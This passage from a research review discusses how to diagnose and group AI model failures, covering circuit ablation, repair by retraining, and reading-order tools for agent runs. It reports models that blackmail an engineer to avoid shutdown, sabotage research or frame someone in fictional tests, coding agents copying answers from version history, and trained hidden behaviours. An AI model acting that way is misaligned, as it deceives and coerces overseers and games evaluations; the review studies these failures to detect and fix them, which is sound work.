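Unlike purity, this average gives every true slice equal weight, so merging away a rare slice lowers the score as much as merging away a common one. But under Precision@10, a slice with only five images can score at most 0.5, even if the method finds it perfectly. The score also does not measure how many found slices a person would have to look through to reach the right one.

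Planted causes are now available for language models too. *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) deliberately breaks agent systems, for example by corrupting a tool's reply or bypassing a safety check, and hides the label from the method that has to diagnose the fault. *AuditBench* (2026) trains hidden behaviours into language models and counts an investigation as successful only if it identifies the specific behaviour. A tester could mix failures from several such faults and check whether a grouping separates them by fault. High scores would need some caution, because almost all the methods that Chirkova and colleagues tested did better on artificial errors than on real ones, most by a wide margin.

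### Looking for a shared cause inside the network

If two failures come from the same faulty computation, switching it off should stop both. In *RESCUE*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried this on ten error patterns in school mathematics, five for each of two 8-billion-parameter models. For each pattern, they started from one failure and had a language model write 100 variants with different names and numbers but the same steps. They searched for a small set of rows in the model's weight matrices, called a circuit, whose removal made the model answer correctly without breaking answers it already got right. Each circuit contained less than 1% of the rows they considered.

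To test whether a circuit depended on the wording, they reworded the problems without changing the quantities or the solution, then switched off the original circuit again. The table shows the share of correct answers, averaged over each model's five patterns.

| Model | Original wording | Original, circuit off | Reworded | Reworded, circuit off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2% | 89% | 10% | 25% |
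| Llama-3.1-8B | 20% | 94% | 29% | 75% |

For Llama, the circuit seems to capture much of what goes wrong regardless of wording. For Qwen it mostly does not, so by this test a failure on a problem and a failure on its paraphrase would usually have different causes. That may be true, or the search may have fitted the circuit to the original wording. The search used four fifths of the original problems, so the high scores in the third column are partly scores on its training data.

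Correcting a whole group of failures by switching off one circuit does not prove that they share a cause. Liu and colleagues also searched each model for a single circuit to account for a mixed collection of mathematical failures. Switching off that circuit raised Qwen's accuracy on the collection from 0% to 50.5% and Llama's from 6% to 69%. These circuits were larger, at about 1.4–1.5% of the rows, and may have combined several smaller ones. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) argues more generally that an intervention which reduces errors does not identify a unique root cause, because changing one stage of a computation also changes the stages after it.

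Some failures may have no compact cause. *Fragile Reasoning* (2026) studied wrong answers that appear when someone rewords a question without changing its meaning. Repairs aimed at particular layers fixed at most 12% of the failures in any of three models, and an attempt to edit one model's weights directly made it slightly worse. Circuits that researchers have mapped for other purposes may not help either. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (Zhang and Geng, 2026) tested circuits that closely reproduce a model's correct answers and found that many miss most of its errors.

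The test also takes a lot of work and computation. Liu and colleagues needed the model's weights, a corrected answer for every failure and two rounds of training for each circuit. They had sorted the failures into patterns beforehand. A tester with unsorted failures would have to find a circuit for one failure or one tentative group, then try it on all the others.

### Training on one group and testing another

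The closest equivalent of a bug fix is to train the model on some failures from group A and see which other failures disappear. The tester then needs to check the held-out failures from group A, the failures from group B, and a set of unrelated tasks. If the held-out group A failures remain, the fix has not worked and the test provides no evidence about any other group. If they disappear and group B's failures disappear too, A and B may share a cause. The unrelated tasks show whether the training has changed the model more generally.

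Chen and colleagues ran a small version of this test on an image classifier that often failed on white, sitting teddy bears. They trained it on 20 more images of such bears and measured its accuracy on three sets of images.

| Images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| White, sitting teddy bears | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Error slices that share one of these features | 84.0% | 86.2% |
| Other error slices | 82.9% | 79.1% |

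They conclude that error slices are not distinct bugs, since fixing one slightly improved related ones. That is plausible, but the improvement was only 2.2 percentage points in one experiment on one slice, and the unrelated slices got worse by more than that. Adding a length check to the weekday function doesn't make some other input overflow, but training a model to fix one failure can cause another. In an example from *A Semantic-based Optimization Approach for Repairing LLMs* (2025), a model wrote "script" in a command where it should have written "job". Two repair methods corrected this but also made the model write "job" in an earlier place where it was wrong.

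More careful training can limit the damage. When Liu and colleagues repaired five patterns one after another, adjusting only the weights in each circuit, no earlier repair lost more than 8 percentage points. By contrast, a standard fine-tuning method applied to the mixed failures reduced Llama's accuracy on a general mathematics test from 73% to 50%. After that kind of training, a tester could hardly tell which failures belonged together.

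### One failure, several fixes

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides the most informative evidence about fixes, although the work was meant to improve a model, not to sort its failures. Anthropic had found that its models sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. For example, a model that learned it was about to be shut down might blackmail the engineer responsible. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in an average of 22% of runs across three such tests, which involved blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

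The obvious fix, training the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas, reduced the rate only to 15%. Kutasov and colleagues then trained it on new answers to the same kind of dilemma, in which the AI also discussed the ethics of its choice, and the rate fell to about 3%. Nearly three times as much of this data reduced it to about 1%.

By then the model had almost stopped failing the tests, but training on these dilemmas had not reduced misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues warn that training so close to a test is likely to "narrowly fix the symptom without addressing the underlying problem". Such training also makes the problem harder to detect, because the test no longer reveals it.

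Training on a different dataset generalised better. In it, a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks the AI for advice, and the AI gives a careful answer based on the principles Anthropic wants it to follow. The AI is never in the dilemma and has no tools to misuse. This training matched the 1% result with 3 million tokens instead of 85 million, and the model also did better in the audits. The reasoning in the answers seems to have mattered more than the subject. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the principles better, the rate of misbehaviour was 19%.

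Suppose a tester used these training runs to decide which failures were the same. After the first run, most of the dilemma failures remained, so the tester might conclude that even very similar dilemmas involve different problems. After training on dilemmas with reasons, the test failures would look like one problem and the audit failures like another. After training on advice, both would improve together and might look like one problem. All three runs start from the same model with the same failures and differ only in the fix.

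A fix can therefore be too narrow to define a type of failure, because the model may learn to recognise a familiar scenario without changing how it behaves elsewhere. A fix can also be too broad. Training a model to refuse every request would stop it from blackmailing anyone or giving dangerous instructions, but that would not mean those failures had the same cause. For ordinary programs, Klees and colleagues exclude such fixes by requiring the fix to be minimal. There is no agreed way to tell which of two training runs is the smaller fix. For example, the advice data has fewer tokens than the dilemma data, yet it changed more of the model's behaviour.

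Comparing several groups of failures under the same kind of training is more useful than getting a single yes or no. With 20 groups, a tester could train 20 copies of the model, each on one group, and test every copy on all 20. Groups that improve together under several kinds of training, while performance on unrelated tasks stays the same, are good candidates for merging. However, training on group A may fix group B even if training on B does not fix A.

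Some failures do have a clean patch because their cause is outside the network. Zhong and colleagues found that agents taking the coding test Commit0 could copy the answers from each project's version history. After the maintainers removed the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models lost about 12 percentage points each. That one repair closed the loophole for all five models without changing their weights. When a failure depends on a tool, a file or a faulty check, testers should try repairing that before they retrain a model.

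### Twenty readings for 5,000 failures

Suppose that an expert has time to read 20 of 5,000 failures, and that five of the 5,000 are of a rare and serious type. If the expert picks at random, the chance of seeing at least one of the five is

$$1 - \binom{4995}{20} \bigg/ \binom{5000}{20} \approx 2\%.$$

Grouping can make this much better or somewhat worse.

| Grouping | What the expert reads | Chance of seeing the rare type |
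|---|---|---|
| None | 20 failures at random | 2% |
| Correct, with at most 20 groups | One from each group | 100% |
| 20 groups, with the five merged into a group of 1,000 | One from each group | 0.5% |
| 200 groups, with the five in a group of their own | One from each of 20 random groups | 10% |
| 200 groups, with each of the five in its own group | One from each of 20 random groups | 41% |

Merging the five failures into the large group makes the expert a quarter as likely to see one of them as with no grouping. Splitting does much less harm here. Even with ten times as many groups as the expert can read, the expert is more likely to find the rare type than by reading at random, and splitting that type into five groups improves the odds further.

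Zhong and colleagues measured reading effort on real agent runs by counting how many actions a person would read before reaching the first confirmed misbehaviour. Their tool, Hodoscope, places summaries of agents' actions on a map and looks for areas where one set of runs, such as those of a particular model, has more actions than the others. It then repeatedly picks the action $i$ with the highest

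$$\text{score}(i) = w_i \times \min_{j \in S} \|x_i - x_j\|,$$

where $x_i$ is the action's position, $S$ is the set of actions already picked, and $w_i$ is larger in areas where that set of runs is overrepresented.

| Reading order | Commit0 | ImpossibleBench | SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hodoscope | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| Distance from earlier picks only | 11 | 149 | 40 |
| Density-based clusters | 4 | 20 | 87 |
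| Random | 6 | 91 | 29 |

All three are coding tests, and the figures are averages over ten repetitions. Clustering beat random reading on two of them but took three times as long on the third, SWE-bench. Always choosing the action least like those already read was worse than random reading on all three, probably because most unusual actions are harmless. Variety helped only when combined with a clue about where to look.

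Hodoscope relies on comparing sets of runs, so it is weakest for a failure that every model shares. The measurements also stop at the first misbehaviour of a known kind, so they don't show how many readings it would take to find a second kind with only five examples.
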